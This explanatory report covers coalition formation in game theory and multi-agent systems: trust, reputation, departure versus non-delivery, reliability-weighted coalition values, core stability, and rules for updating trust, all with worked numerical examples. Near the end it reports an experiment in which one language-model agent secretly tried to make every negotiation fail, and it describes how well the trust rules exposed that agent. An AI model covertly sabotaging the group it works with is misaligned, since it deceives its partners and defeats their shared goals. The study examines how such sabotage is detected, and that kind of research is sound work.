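# How trust, reputation and the risk of defection shape coalitions of self-interested agents

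## What do coalition, defection, trust and reputation mean here?

Coalition formation is the study of how separate agents come to act as a group, which groups they form, and how they share what a group earns. An agent is anything that makes its own choices, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a program that trades on someone's behalf. A self-interested agent chooses whatever benefits it most, and joins others only because it expects to do better by doing so. Most of the definitions come from cooperative game theory, a branch of economics. Research on multi-agent systems, a branch of computer science, supplies most of the models in which agents remember how others have treated them.

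An agent that joins a coalition out of self-interest may also leave it out of self-interest. In their textbook, Chalkiadakis, Elkind and Wooldridge describe cooperative game theory as the study of self-interested agents in settings where binding agreements are possible. Members can rely on a promise to stay if it is binding. Otherwise, each member has to judge how likely the others are to keep their word, which makes trust and reputation relevant.

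### Coalitions and what they are worth

A coalition is a group of agents that agree to act together for a gain they could not get separately. Griffiths and Luck (2003), in *Coalition Formation through Motivation and Trust*, distinguish it from a team, which forms for one task and tends to need every member until the task is over, whereas a coalition usually lasts longer and often lets members come and go. In the mathematics, any non-empty set of agents counts as a coalition, even a single agent.

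A coalition structure is a division of all the agents into separate coalitions. For three agents, Payne and Riley (2026), in *From Necklaces to Coalitions*, list seven possible coalitions (three single agents, three pairs and the trio) and five coalition structures: everyone together, everyone apart, and three ways to pair two agents and leave the third alone. In general, *n* agents can form 2ⁿ − 1 different coalitions, which is more than a million for twenty agents.

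The characteristic function gives each of these coalitions a number, its value. In the standard version, the value depends only on who the members are, which is a significant simplification because what outsiders do can matter too. Airiau (2013), in *Cooperative games and multiagent systems*, describes a small company that might survive against several small rivals, but not once some of those rivals join forces.

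What members can do with the value divides the field in two. In a game with transferable utility, the coalition earns a sum and the members split it, so they can keep a restless partner by paying it more. In a hedonic game no such payment is possible. Each agent simply prefers some companions to others, and, as Aziz and Savani (2016), in *Hedonic games*, put the defining feature, it cares only about who is in its own coalition and not about how the remaining agents group themselves. A common way to put numbers on this is to let each agent assign a value to every other agent and add up the values of its companions. Zech and Bullinger (2025), in *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, write the rule as

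u_A(C) = sum of v_A(j) over all members j of C other than A.

If A values B at 5, C at 3 and D at −2, then a coalition with all three is worth 6 to A, and the same coalition without D is worth 8.

This report uses the same example from here on. Agent A belongs to a coalition with three partners, B, C and D. If all three stay, A itself gains 1,000, which is not a total for the four to share.

A cannot be sure of getting the 1,000. The usual way to value an uncertain payoff is to calculate its expected utility, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose that with probability 0.8 everyone stays and A gets 1,000, and with probability 0.2 somebody leaves and A gets nothing. The expected utility is 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 0 = 800, so A should turn down a certain 700 elsewhere but accept a certain 850. If A could still rescue 300 from a broken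 coalition, the expected utility would rise to 860, and A should refuse the 850 too. It is harder to say where the 0.8 comes from when A holds separate opinions of B, C and D.

### Departure, non-delivery and expulsion

"Defection" covers two acts, departure and non-delivery. Departure means leaving a coalition, usually to join another, as when B accepts a better offer and the other three members carry on without B. Non-delivery means staying in the coalition but failing to do or pay one's part, as when C delivers promised goods a month late or not at all.

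The literature on trust mostly treats defection as non-delivery. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) gives the examples of an agent that breaks the terms of a contract, sells poor goods, delivers late or does not pay. The literature on hedonic games covers only departures, because those games model only membership. Results from one do not automatically apply to the other. A departure either happens or does not, and the remaining members are very likely to notice it. Non-delivery comes in degrees (Ramchurn and colleagues would count a slight delay as poor cooperation rather than complete defection), and it may not be discovered until the work is due. An agent can also be reliable in one respect but not the other. For example, D might deliver everything on time while a member but leave at the first better offer.

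Expulsion, in which the other members decide to remove an agent, is neither leaving nor failing to deliver. The coalition structure afterwards looks the same as if the agent had left voluntarily, so anyone who judges agents only by a list of past memberships will confuse the two. An expelled agent may well have failed to deliver, but its absence is not evidence that it would have left.

### Trust, reputation and liking

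Trust is one agent's estimate of how likely another is to stay in the coalition or deliver what it promised. Griffiths and Luck place it on a scale from 0, complete distrust, to 1, blind trust. Agents can differ in how far they trust the same agent. For example, A may trust B at 0.9 while C, whose experience with B has been worse, trusts B at 0.4, and neither number measures how far B trusts anyone.

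Trust values are probabilities in some models and only rank partners in others. Griffiths and Luck state that their numbers only serve for comparison and are "not meaningful in themselves", so 0.8 is better than 0.6 but does not mean an eight-in-ten chance. Vassileva, Breban and Horsch, in *Agent Reasoning Mechanism for Long-term Coalitions Based on Decision Making and Trust*, use a probability, which an agent estimates by counting how many of its past dealings with a partner succeeded. This is the chance that a trade succeeds, not the chance that the partner stays. A calculation of expected utility can multiply a payoff by a trust value only if that value is the probability of the event that produces the payoff.

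Reputation is an estimate of an agent's reliability built from the reports of many others. Ramchurn and colleagues distinguish it from trust by source. Trust comes from direct dealings, while reputation comes mainly from other agents and eventually feeds into trust. They say they chose this distinction for convenience in comparing models, and other writers define the terms differently. Their everyday example is the auction site eBay, where buyers rated sellers +1 or −1 and the site added up the ratings. A buyer who has never dealt with a seller can use this score, but it will be too high if disappointed buyers keep quiet. A's trust in B can therefore differ from B's reputation. If B has let A down twice, A has good reason to distrust B even if B's reputation is spotless.

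A third concept, liking, is how much an agent values another's company when they are together. The values of 5, 3 and −2 above measure liking. Boehmer, Bullinger and Kerkmann (2022), in *Causes of Stability in Dynamic Coalition Formation*, call an agent with a positive value a friend and one with a negative value an enemy. Unlike a probability, liking has no upper limit. A may value D more than any other partner and still think D is the most likely to leave.

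Some early trust models blur this distinction. Breban and Vassileva, in *A Coalition Formation Mechanism Based on Inter-Agent Trust Relationships*, define trust as an agent's belief that it will have satisfactory transactions with another, and they let it reflect similar preferences as well as reliability. In their model, two agents who fail to agree on a price each record a bad experience, so an honest vendor whose prices are too high for a buyer loses that buyer's trust. That may be a sensible way to predict future sales, but it is a poor way to predict who will desert. The model of Boehmer and colleagues does the reverse and treats desertion as a reason for dislike. Members who resent an agent for leaving them like it less, but they form no estimate of whether it will leave again.

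### When nobody wants to move

A coalition structure is Nash stable if no agent would gain by moving to another coalition or going alone while everyone else stays put. Many games have no Nash stable structure. Boehmer and colleagues give the example of Alice, who wants to be alone, and Bob, who wants to be with Alice. Alice leaves whenever they are together, and Bob then follows her.

The running example in Aziz and Savani shows a less obvious problem. Three agents all like pairs best and the trio least. Agent 1 would rather pair with 2 than with 3, agent 2 with 3 than with 1, and agent 3 with 1 than with 2. If 1 and 2 start together, agent 2 leaves to join 3, then 3 leaves to join 1, then 1 leaves to join 2, which restores the original pair. Each move benefits the agent who leaves and makes the agent left behind worse off.

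Nash stability does not take into account whether other agents object to a move. Zech and Bullinger set out the variants that do. One variant lets the members of the new coalition refuse a newcomer, which makes Alice and Bob's game stable because Alice can refuse Bob. Agents 1, 2 and 3 still cycle under this rule, because the newcomer is always welcome. Their cycle stops if the members whom the mover would leave can veto the move, since agent 1 would not let agent 2 go. Every hedonic game is guaranteed a stable state only when both groups must consent. Real coalitions seldom have such a veto, and much of the interest in trust and reputation is in whether the prospect of losing them can prevent some of the moves that a veto would block.

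A division of gains is in the core if no subgroup can do better for all its members by leaving together and sharing what it earns alone. Airiau gives an example with three agents, where agents 1 and 2 can earn 90 as a pair, 1 and 3 can earn 80, 2 and 3 can earn 70, and all three together earn 120. Each pair must receive at least what it could earn by itself. These minimums add up to 240 and count every agent twice, so the three agents need at least 120 to meet them. Since they earn exactly 120, the only division in the core gives 50 to agent 1, 40 to agent 2 and 30 to agent 3.

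*Cooperative Games*, a set of lecture slides by Airiau, lowers the total slightly, to 105, which leaves the core empty, so no division of it is stable. The three agents begin with 35 each. Agent 3 offers to form a pair with agent 1 at 40 each, but agent 2 offers agent 1 a pair at 45 each. Agent 3 then offers agent 2 46 to form a pair and keeps 24. Agent 1, left with nothing, proposes that all three work together again, with 33 for agent 1, 47 for agent 2 and 25 for agent 3. But agents 1 and 2 would receive 80 between them under that plan and can earn 90 as a pair, so the bargaining can start again.

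An arrangement can be in the core without being Nash stable, or Nash stable without being in the core. Suppose Alice and Bob live apart, and Bob wants to live with Alice but she doesn't want to live with him. This arrangement is in the core because Bob cannot form a pair without Alice's agreement, but it is not Nash stable because Nash stability allows him to move in without it. Now suppose three agents gain if all three join together but lose if only two do. Staying apart is Nash stable because no agent gains by moving alone, but it is not in the core because all three would gain by joining together.

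### From single purchases to lasting membership

The question of trust inside coalitions grew out of work on electronic markets. In 2000 Tsvetovat and Sycara described buying clubs of software agents. A leader negotiated a bulk discount with suppliers, recruited members, collected their payments and passed on the goods, and then the club disbanded. Breban and Vassileva complained in *Long-term Coalitions for the Electronic Marketplace* (2001) that such coalitions lasted only one transaction, and that an agent chose its next one with no memory of the last. Searching again each time took a lot of resources, and the number and size of coalitions fluctuated.

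Their review also covers Lerman and Shehory's 2000 model, in which an agent joined a coalition by placing an order and could leave by withdrawing it. Even a very small rate of leaving let the system settle into a steady state, and the gain in total utility was more than twice as large as when agents could not leave. Leaving is therefore not always harmful, because an agent stuck in a poor coalition can't use its abilities elsewhere.

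Breban and Vassileva proposed coalitions of customers and vendors that last through many transactions. Members give each other a discount and may join or leave whenever they like. The contract between them is informal, so each agent must rely on its own trust in the others. After every attempted trade, it revises that trust and decides whether to stay, leave, join another coalition or found a new one. In the fuller version of 2002, Vassileva and colleagues made joining and leaving free of charge. Only trades changed trust, so leaving a coalition did not in itself lower other agents' trust in the one that left.

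In Ghaffarizadeh's (2013) *History Based Coalition Formation in Hedonic Context Using Trust*, an agent's decision to stay in a coalition or leave it changes the other members' trust in it, and they use that trust to work out the expected utility of coalitions. Agents in the earlier models of Lerman and Shehory and of Breban and Vassileva could also leave, but they did not lose trust for doing so. Ghaffarizadeh's abstract presents the freedom to leave as the novelty and wrongly says that agents in previous models could not leave once they had joined.

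## How does doubt about one member change what a coalition is worth?

A's coalition with B, C and D brings A 1,000 if all three partners stay. A trusts each partner to a different degree, so it has to combine three trust values into one expected utility to compare the coalition with an outside offer. That expected utility depends mostly on what A would still have if a partner left.

### When one departure ruins everything

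Ghaffarizadeh's model uses the simplest rule. An agent takes the utility it would get from the coalition and multiplies it by its trust in each of the other members:

expected utility of C for A = u_A(C) × product of t_A(j) over all members j of C other than A,

where t_A(j) is A's trust in j. The trust values multiplied together are the trust product. It equals the chance that nobody leaves, provided that each trust value is the probability that the partner stays and that the partners' decisions are independent. If A trusts B, C and D at 0.9 each, the trust product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and the coalition is worth 729 to A. If trust in B falls to 0.5, the figure drops to 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 405.

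This rule gives a coalition value only if everybody stays. That is correct when every member is indispensable. Otherwise it is too pessimistic, and the error grows with the size of the group. If A trusts every partner at 0.9, the trust product is 0.35 for ten partners and 0.12 for twenty. A newcomer trusted at 0.9 must raise A's gain by 11% to make up for the added risk, and a newcomer trusted at 0.5 must double it. Even a member who contributes nothing lowers the product, and if A's trust in that member is 0, the whole coalition is worth nothing under this rule.

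### When the others can carry on

Bachrach, Meir and colleagues (2011), in *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games*, proposed a rule that also counts the partial outcomes. They call it the reliability extension. It starts from an ordinary cooperative game, gives each agent i a probability r_i of "surviving" (still taking part when it matters), and values a coalition at what its survivors can be expected to earn:

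vʳ(C) = sum over all subsets S of C of [product of r_i for i in S] × [product of (1 − r_j) for j in C but not in S] × v(S).

The two products together give the probability that exactly the members of S remain. The paper defines the rule for simple games, in which a coalition either wins (1) or loses (0), and a footnote extends it to games with any values.

Its first example is a communication network in which each agent owns one link. Each link works with probability 1/2, and the network earns 1 if a message gets through. A route of three links in a row works only if all three do, so it is worth 1/8, which equals the trust product. If a fourth agent adds a direct link beside that route, the message fails only if both routes fail. This has probability 7/8 × 1/2 = 7/16, so the coalition is now worth 9/16. The fourth agent has made the coalition four and a half times as valuable, even though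 the trust product has halved to 1/16.

To apply the subset formula, A must know what it would keep after each possible set of departures. Suppose A is certain to stay and would get 600 with one partner missing, 200 with two missing and nothing with all three missing.

| Partners who leave | A gets | Probability if trust in B is 0.9 | Probability if trust in B is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.729 | 0.405 |
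| One | 600 | 0.243 | 0.495 |
| Two | 200 | 0.027 | 0.095 |
| All three | 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| **Expected utility** | | **880** | **721** |

The same doubt about B lowers the coalition's value to A by 324 under the trust product and by 159 under the subset formula. The choice of formula can determine what A does. If A had a guaranteed offer of 800 elsewhere, it would leave under the trust product even while it trusted everyone at 0.9. Under the subset formula, it would stay until its trust in B fell.

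Doubt about a member can raise a coalition's expected worth under the subset formula and lower it under the trust product. In the hedonic example, A values B at 5, C at 3 and D at −2. When a coalition's worth is a sum of separate contributions like these, the subset formula reduces to multiplying each contribution by the trust in that partner and adding the results. With trust of 0.9 in everyone, A expects 4.5 + 2.7 − 1.8 = 5.4. If A's trust that D will stay falls to 0.5, the total rises to 6.2, because A would rather be without D. Under the trust product, the same change lowers the total from 4.4 to 2.4. The subset formula simplifies in the same way when each partner does a separate task, so A can weight each task by its trust in whoever does it. *Trusted kernel-based coalition formation*, by Blankenburg, Dash and colleagues, builds a trust model into repeated coalition formation so that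 agents can choose the most reliable partners.

The subset formula takes more work to compute. Three partners can leave in eight combinations, counting the one where nobody leaves, and twenty partners can leave in more than a million. Bachrach and Shah, in *Reliability Weighted Voting Games*, prove that the exact calculation is computationally hard even for weighted voting games, in which each agent has a weight and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a threshold. But an agent can estimate the answer by repeatedly drawing at random which partners stay and averaging the results. Their bound implies that about 18,400 draws are enough to bring A's estimate within 10 of the true figure with 95% confidence, however many partners it has.

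Finding the values to put into the formula is harder. It uses one number for the group A, C and D, whether B never joined or left halfway through. But a departure may leave behind unfinished work and debts, which make the group worth less than if it had started without B.

### The effect of a single member

The subset formula has a property that makes the effect of doubt about B easy to calculate. Group the outcomes by what B does. If B stays, the other two both stay with probability 0.81, one of them stays with probability 0.18, and neither stays with probability 0.01. A then expects

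0.81 × 1,000 + 0.18 × 600 + 0.01 × 200 = 920.

If B leaves, A expects

0.81 × 600 + 0.18 × 200 + 0.01 × 0 = 522.

With trust t in B, the coalition is worth 920t + 522(1 − t), or 522 + 398t. This is linear in t, so each drop of 0.1 in trust lowers the coalition's value to A by about 40, whether trust falls from 0.9 to 0.8 or from 0.3 to 0.2.

The slope, 398, is also B's expected marginal contribution, the amount B adds to the coalition averaged over which other members stay. B adds 400 if both C and D stay (probability 0.81) or only one does (0.18), and 200 if neither does (0.01). The average is 0.99 × 400 + 0.01 × 200 = 398.

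The mathematics long predates the models of trust. Owen (1972) introduced the multilinear extension of a game, a function that is linear in each agent's variable and equals the game's original values when every variable is 0 or 1. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, interpret each variable as the probability that an agent takes part. The extension is then the same sum over subsets, and its slope in one agent's variable is that agent's expected marginal contribution. Reliability engineers use the same calculation to find which component of a machine matters most. The proof in the University of Oslo's *STK3405* course materials splits the system's reliability into the case where the component works and the case where it fails, as the calculation above does with B.

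Bachrach, Kash and Shah (2012), in *Agent Failures in Totally Balanced Games and Convex Games*, turn this into a rule for updating. If B's reliability changes from p to p′, then

new value = (p′/p) × old value + (1 − p′/p) × value without B.

For A this is (0.5/0.9) × 880 + (0.4/0.9) × 522 = 721. A needs only the old total and the value of the coalition without B, not the rest of the table.

How much B's reliability matters depends on how reliable the others are. If every member is indispensable, the slope is 1,000 times the trust in C times the trust in D. That is 810 when A trusts both at 0.9, but only 250 when it trusts both at 0.5, because B's loyalty is of little use if the others will probably leave. When members can replace each other, one member's reliability matters more if the others are less reliable. Bachrach, Savani and Shah, in *Cooperative Max Games and Agent Failures*, study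 employers who give several agents the same task because some of them may fail. Suppose A gets its 1,000 if at least one of two partners stays, and trusts both at 0.9. The coalition is worth 990, and the slope for the first partner is only 100. If trust in the second partner drops to 0.5, the slope for the first rises to 500.

### When one exit causes others

All these calculations treat departures as independent, but people who work together often leave together, and sometimes one of them is the reason the others stay.

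Igarashi, Ota and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness against Agent Failure in Hedonic Games*, give the example of three allied countries, one of which is on good terms with two that are enemies. In their model with three players, each player values a friend at 3 and an enemy at −1. Each enemy therefore gets 3 − 1 = 2 from the alliance, compared with 0 alone. If the middle country disappears, each enemy gets −1 and wants to leave. Other groupings have the same weakness. For example, if the middle country pairs with one of the enemies and that partner disappears, the middle country joins the other. No division of the three players is certain to stay stable if one of them is lost.

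They also prove when a Nash stable structure can survive the loss of any k players in games of this type with mutual friendships. In each group of players connected by a chain of friendships, either all members must be friends with each other or each member must have at least k + 1 friends. Players in this model disappear because of outside events, such as a country's bankruptcy, rather than because they had a better offer, but the remaining members face the same problem in either case.

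Now suppose that C and D each stay with probability 0.9 if B stays, and that both leave if B leaves. A gets 920 on average if B stays and nothing otherwise, so the coalition is worth 828 when A's trust in B is 0.9 and 460 when it is 0.5. The formula for independent departures gave 880 and 721, so its overestimate grows from 6% to 57% as A's trust in B falls.

Linked departures can make a coalition worth more or less than independent ones. Suppose the 0.9 for C and D already includes the cases where they follow B out, so that all three stay with probability 0.9 and all three leave with probability 0.1. A then expects 900, slightly more than the 880 for independent departures with the same trust values. The first and second departures each reduce A's payoff by 400 and the third by only 200, so A does slightly better when the same expected number of departures happen together. Two partners who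 back each other up are worth less when their departures are linked, at 900 compared with 990 when they are independent.

When C and D follow B, B's importance also depends on how A measures it. *The Prediction Value* (Koster, Kurz and colleagues, 2013) compares two measures. The expected marginal contribution removes B from the group and leaves everyone else in place, and it is still 398 when B stays. The paper's prediction value is the expected worth if B stays minus the expected worth if B leaves, or 920 − 0 = 920. The difference of 522 is what C and D bring in, which A also loses when they follow B out. The two measures agree if membership is independent but can differ widely otherwise.

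In their opening example, an extreme case they credit to Moshé Machover, five voters decide by simple majority. Either at most one votes yes or at least four do, and the twelve possible combinations are equally likely. Because the vote never splits three to two, no single voter can change the result, and everyone's expected marginal contribution is zero. Yet a proposal passes with probability 5/6 if a given voter supports it and 1/6 if that voter opposes it, so each voter's prediction value is 2/3.

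The prediction value measures how worried A should be when it learns that a member is leaving, but it is a poor guide to how much A should spend on keeping that member. When C and D follow B, C's prediction value is about 695, because C's departure is often a sign that B has left. But if C stays only because A pays it to, A gains 400, and B is no more likely to stay than before.

### Why unreliable members can make a coalition more stable

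Doubt about whether useful members will take part lowers the value of a coalition, but it can also make the coalition easier to hold together. In Airiau's bargaining example, three agents earn 90, 80 or 70 in pairs, nothing alone and 105 together, which is 15 less than a core requires. Suppose we change the example so that each agent takes part with probability 0.8. A pair earns something only if both members take part, so the pairs expect 57.6, 51.2 and 44.8, and a core requires at least 76.8. The trio expects 84.48, because if one member drops out, the other two can still earn what they would as a pair. It can therefore divide its earnings stably, for example as 34.56, 28.16 and 21.76. Unreliability hurts the pairs more because they have no spare member. In this game, a core exists whenever the agents are equally likely to take part and that probability is 8/9 or less.

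Bachrach and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a network of five links, each owned by one agent. A message can travel over links a and b, over c and d, or over a, e and d. If all the links are reliable, the core is empty. Links a and b can earn the full reward of 1 without the others, and so can c and d. Keeping both pairs from leaving would take 2, but there is only 1 to share.

Now let a, d and e work with probability 0.5, and b and c with probability 0.1. The pair a and b is worth 0.05, as is the pair c and d, the route a, e, d is worth 0.125, and the whole network is worth 0.19875. The paper gives 0.05 to b, 0.05 to d and 0.09875 to e, but that division is not in the core. Links a, c, d and e can earn 0.1625 by themselves and would receive only 0.14875. The result still holds, because another division works:

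- a receives 0.05
- d receives 0.05
- e receives 0.09875
- b and c receive nothing

Each pair then gets exactly the 0.05 it could earn alone, and a, b, c and d together get 0.1, more than the 0.0975 they could earn without e. Every other group also gets at least what it could earn. Without e, the core is empty again even though the links are just as unreliable, because the two pairs must still get at least 0.1 between them and the four links together earn only 0.0975.

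In some games, unreliability can never destroy stability. A game is totally balanced if every group of its agents, taken as a game of its own, has a core. Bachrach, Kash and Shah prove that such a game stays totally balanced whatever the agents' reliabilities. A core survives because every possible group of survivors has a stable division, and paying each agent the average of its shares in these divisions, weighted by the probability of each group, is also stable. No subgroup can gain by leaving under any of these divisions, so none can gain on average. Bachrach, Meir and colleagues had proved in 2011 that a core survives in convex games, where an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. They also stated that any game that is not convex loses its core for some set of reliabilities. Bachrach, Kash and Shah correct this, since a game can be totally balanced without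 being convex.

In a simple game that has a core when everyone is reliable, introducing failures can't empty it. Some agent in such a game has a veto, meaning that nobody can win without it, and paying everything to agents with a veto remains stable. But if the agents are already unreliable, a further fall in reliability can empty the core. Bachrach, Kash and Shah give an example with five voters whose weights are 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, a threshold of 6, and reliabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 1, 1 and 0.5. The core is non-empty until the fifth voter's reliability drops to 0.1. The second and third voters can earn 0.6 as a pair, and the first and fourth can earn 0.1, so a stable division must give the five voters at least 0.7 in total. The drop reduces their joint value from 0.82 to 0.676, which is too little, but it doesn't change what either pair can earn because the fifth voter belongs to neither.

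Bachrach and Shah simulated a million weighted voting games with five to ten agents, giving all the agents in a game the same reliability and varying it from 0.01 to 1. The less reliable the agents were, the more often the game had a core. The outside subsidy needed to keep everyone together also shrank, as did the smallest cost of leaving that would have the same effect. These two declines are weaker evidence than the rise in games with a core, because both amounts are in the same units as the payoffs, which all get smaller as reliability falls.

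This kind of stability depends on an agreement the agents make before they know who will fail. Bachrach and Shah have such contracts in mind, since firms may refuse to join a project if they could do the work and then go unpaid because of a failure. In the three-agent example, if everyone turns up, the agents have 105 to share and the pairs can again earn 90, 80 and 70, so the original quarrel returns unless the contract binds them.

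The theory also treats reliability as a fixed and publicly known number. This assumption is more suitable for a cable that may break than for a partner who may get a better offer. In the five-link network, the stable division pays b and c nothing, so a self-interested owner of b would have no reason to keep the link running even a tenth of the time. If A trusts B more than C does, A and C will disagree about what the coalition is worth, and C may reject a division that A considers generous.

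### When trust itself produces the gain

So far, trust has been an estimate of what a partner will do. In Mikulski (2013), in *Cooperative Trust Games*, it also determines how much agents gain from each other and how far they expose themselves. Two agents who trust each other share more information and spend less on watching each other. Mikulski calls the benefit trust synergy. But an agent that relies on another can also get hurt, and this exposure is its trust liability. The value of a coalition is the synergy minus the liability, added up over all its pairs:

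v(C) = sum over pairs i, j in C of [σ_ij × t_ij × t_ji − λ_ij × t_ij − λ_ji × t_ji].

Here t_ij is i's trust in j, σ_ij is the most the pair can gain, and λ_ij is how much i exposes to j when i trusts j fully. The pair gains only if each agent trusts the other, while each agent's exposure depends only on its own trust.

Suppose A and B could gain 100 together and each would expose 30. With full trust on both sides, the pair is worth 100 − 30 − 30 = 40. If both trust at 0.9, it is worth 81 − 27 − 27 = 27. At 0.5 it is worth 25 − 15 − 15 = −5, which is worse than if neither trusted the other at all. If A trusts B at 0.9 but B trusts A at only 0.2, the value falls further, to 18 − 27 − 6 = −15. Mikulski proves that a pair can never gain if its maximum synergy is smaller than the sum of the two exposures, and that the members of such a pair do best not to trust each other at all.

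If A's trust in B falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while B still trusts A at 0.9, the value of the pair drops from 27 to 3. The loss would be the same however much A trusted C and D, because the formula adds up pairs. In the subset formula, the effect of doubt about B depends on who else is likely to be there.

Mikulski applies the model to a convoy of four vehicles in single file. The synergy of two vehicles is the number of vehicles that move forward if those two do, and the exposure of each is the number of vehicles ahead that could block it. If all the vehicles fully trust each other, the convoy is worth 2. The third and fourth vehicles lose 1 as a pair, so the convoy's worth rises to 3 if they stop trusting each other. It is enough for the leader and each vehicle behind it to trust each other.

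The formula makes sense only if t measures how much an agent relies on another. Mikulski defines t as the probability that the other agent is trustworthy, and adds that it can also be the probability of allowing the other to interact. These are different quantities, because an agent can choose how much to rely on a partner but not how reliable that partner is. If t were B's reliability, the expected loss from a failure by B would be proportional to 1 − t and would shrink as t rose, but in this model the exposure grows.

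The model also explains too little about how trusted third parties help. In Mikulski's example, a buyer and a seller do not trust each other enough to trade directly, but will trade through an escrow agent that holds the payment until the goods arrive. In the formula, the agent forms a valuable pair with each of them, which can outweigh the loss between buyer and seller but does not change it. In practice, escrow is meant to reduce that loss by preventing the seller from taking the money and sending nothing.

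## How far should one departure lower the others' trust?

In the calculations so far, A's trust in B was given. In practice, A has to estimate it from B's behaviour and revise it when B leaves. Suppose B stays with A for 20 rounds, where a round is one opportunity to change coalition, and then leaves in the next. Later, B is available again, and A has to judge how likely B is to stay this time.

### Three rules and one history

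In Ghaffarizadeh's model, trust starts at 0.5, rises by 0.01 for each round a member stays, and falls by 0.05 when the member leaves. A's trust in B rises to 0.70 over the 20 rounds, then falls to 0.65 when B leaves.

The paper by Vassileva and colleagues applies a counting rule to trades, but the rule works equally well for stays. If B has stayed in n out of N rounds,

trust = (n + 1) / (N + 2).

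This formula comes from applying Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence, to an agent that starts by considering every probability of staying between 0 and 1 equally likely. The agent's revised opinion is a curve over those probabilities called a Beta distribution, and the formula gives its mean. The paper calls this the maximum likelihood estimate, but that would be n/N, which is 0 if a partner leaves in the first round. The formula gives such a partner 1/3. For B, it gives 21/22, or 0.95, before the departure and 21/23, or 0.91, after it.

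Vassileva and colleagues took their third rule, fading memory, from a 1999 model by Jonker and Treur:

new trust = d × old trust + (1 − d) × latest experience.

Here the latest experience is 1 for a stay and 0 for a departure, and a higher d gives the past more weight. When B leaves, A's trust in B falls from 0.94 to 0.85 with d = 0.9, and from almost 1 to 0.50 with d = 0.5. The timing of the departure also matters under this rule. If B had left in the first round and then stayed for 20, trust would be 0.93 with d = 0.9. Counting gives 0.91 whether B leaves first or last.

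The last column of the table shows what the coalition with B, C and D would be worth to A if B rejoined right after leaving. The values come from the subset formula, which gave 522 + 398t for trust of 0.9 in C and D and trust t in B.

| Rule | Trust after 20 stays | After the departure | After 5 more stays | Coalition's worth to A just after the departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 781 |
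| Counting | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 885 |
| Fading memory, d = 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 858 |
| Fading memory, d = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 721 |

If A were guaranteed 800 elsewhere, it would take B back under counting or slow fading but turn B down under fixed steps or fast fading.

Counting is itself a kind of fading memory. Before the latest round, trust was the number of earlier stays plus 1, divided by N + 1. Multiplying by N + 1, adding the latest experience and dividing by N + 2 gives

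new trust = (N + 1)/(N + 2) × old trust + 1/(N + 2) × latest experience.

The newest event therefore has a weight of 1/3 in the first round and 1/23 in the twenty-first, so early events change trust much more than late ones. In terms of fading memory, d starts at 2/3 and rises towards 1.

Vassileva and colleagues noticed this link, but their printed equation sets d equal to 1/(N + 2), which is the value of 1 − d. They also say that d decreases with experience and never exceeds 0.5, when it actually increases and never falls below 2/3. They correctly say that counting puts more emphasis on history and fading memory puts more on recent events, but this contradicts the printed equation.

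Their simulations used d = 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and scored each good experience as 0.2 and each bad one as −0.2. With these settings, trust never leaves the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and its sign always matches the latest experience, however long the record. In one strategy they tested, an agent joins the coalition with the most members it trusts positively. In effect, the agent counts the members with whom its last dealing went well.

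### Where trust ends up

Suppose B leaves in a fraction q of all rounds. Under fixed steps, A's trust changes on average by

0.01 × (1 − q) − 0.05 × q = 0.01 − 0.06q

per round, which is zero when q is 1/6. If B leaves less often than one round in six, trust drifts towards 1. If B leaves more often, trust drifts towards 0. It does not settle at B's true probability of staying, and different step sizes would only move the threshold.

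Fixed steps can give similar partners very different trust values. If trust can't go below 0 or above 1, a partner that stays in 90% of rounds ends up with an average trust of about 0.96, and one that stays in 80% ends up with about 0.13. With three partners that each stay in 80% of rounds, the chance that nobody leaves is 0.8³, or 0.51, but the product of A's trust values would be about 0.002. Once A's trust in a partner has reached 1, the partner can leave every sixth round, and so stay only 83% of the time, without A's trust ever falling below 0.95. Fixed steps may still rank partners correctly, but Ghaffarizadeh's model multiplies the values as if they were probabilities.

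If a partner's probability of staying never changes, the estimate from counting settles at the true value. For a partner that stays in 90% of rounds, counting has a typical error of 0.03 after 100 rounds. The estimate from fading memory keeps fluctuating around the true value, with a typical error of 0.07 when d = 0.9 and 0.17 when d = 0.5. A would do as well by averaging only the last 19 rounds when d = 0.9, or the last 3 when d = 0.5.

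Fading memory detects a change in a partner's behavior sooner than counting does. Suppose B stays for 100 rounds and then starts leaving in every other round. Ten rounds later, counting still gives a trust of 0.95, while fading memory with d = 0.9 has fallen to about 0.67 on average. A compromise is to count but shrink the old counts a little each round. If A multiplies them by 0.9, its trust in B falls from 0.91 after 20 stays to 0.82 after one departure.

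*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this compromise with agents built on language models. Five agents negotiated 20 projects in turn, and one secretly wanted every negotiation to fail, so the study tested obstruction rather than departure. After each game, the honest agents updated their trust in one of two ways. In the first, they reported good and bad observations, and a program added these to the old counts multiplied by 0.9. In the second, they scored their partners themselves and averaged the scores with their old trust, which had a weight of 0.7. Counting gave the saboteur the lowest trust in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments. Averaging did so in 74.0% to 98.1%, depending on the language model, the scoring criteria and the guidance the agents received. The two methods also used different evidence, so the comparison does not isolate the effect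 of the updating rule.

Counting in that experiment worked mainly by raising trust in the honest agents, to between 0.75 and 0.80. Trust in the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to where it began. The agents reported far less negative evidence about the saboteur than positive evidence about the others. A rule for lowering trust has little effect if agents seldom record anything that would trigger it.

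### Does a departure deserve extra weight?

Fixed steps make a departure count five times as much as a stay. With counting, the ratio rises with trust. If the newest event has weight w and trust is t, a stay raises trust by w × (1 − t) and a departure lowers it by w × t. A departure therefore has t/(1 − t) times the effect of a stay, which is nine times at a trust of 0.9 and equal at 0.5. A departure is more surprising from a partner that A trusts, so A learns more from it. The five-to-one ratio is right only at a trust of 5/6, where the partner leaves in one round out of six.

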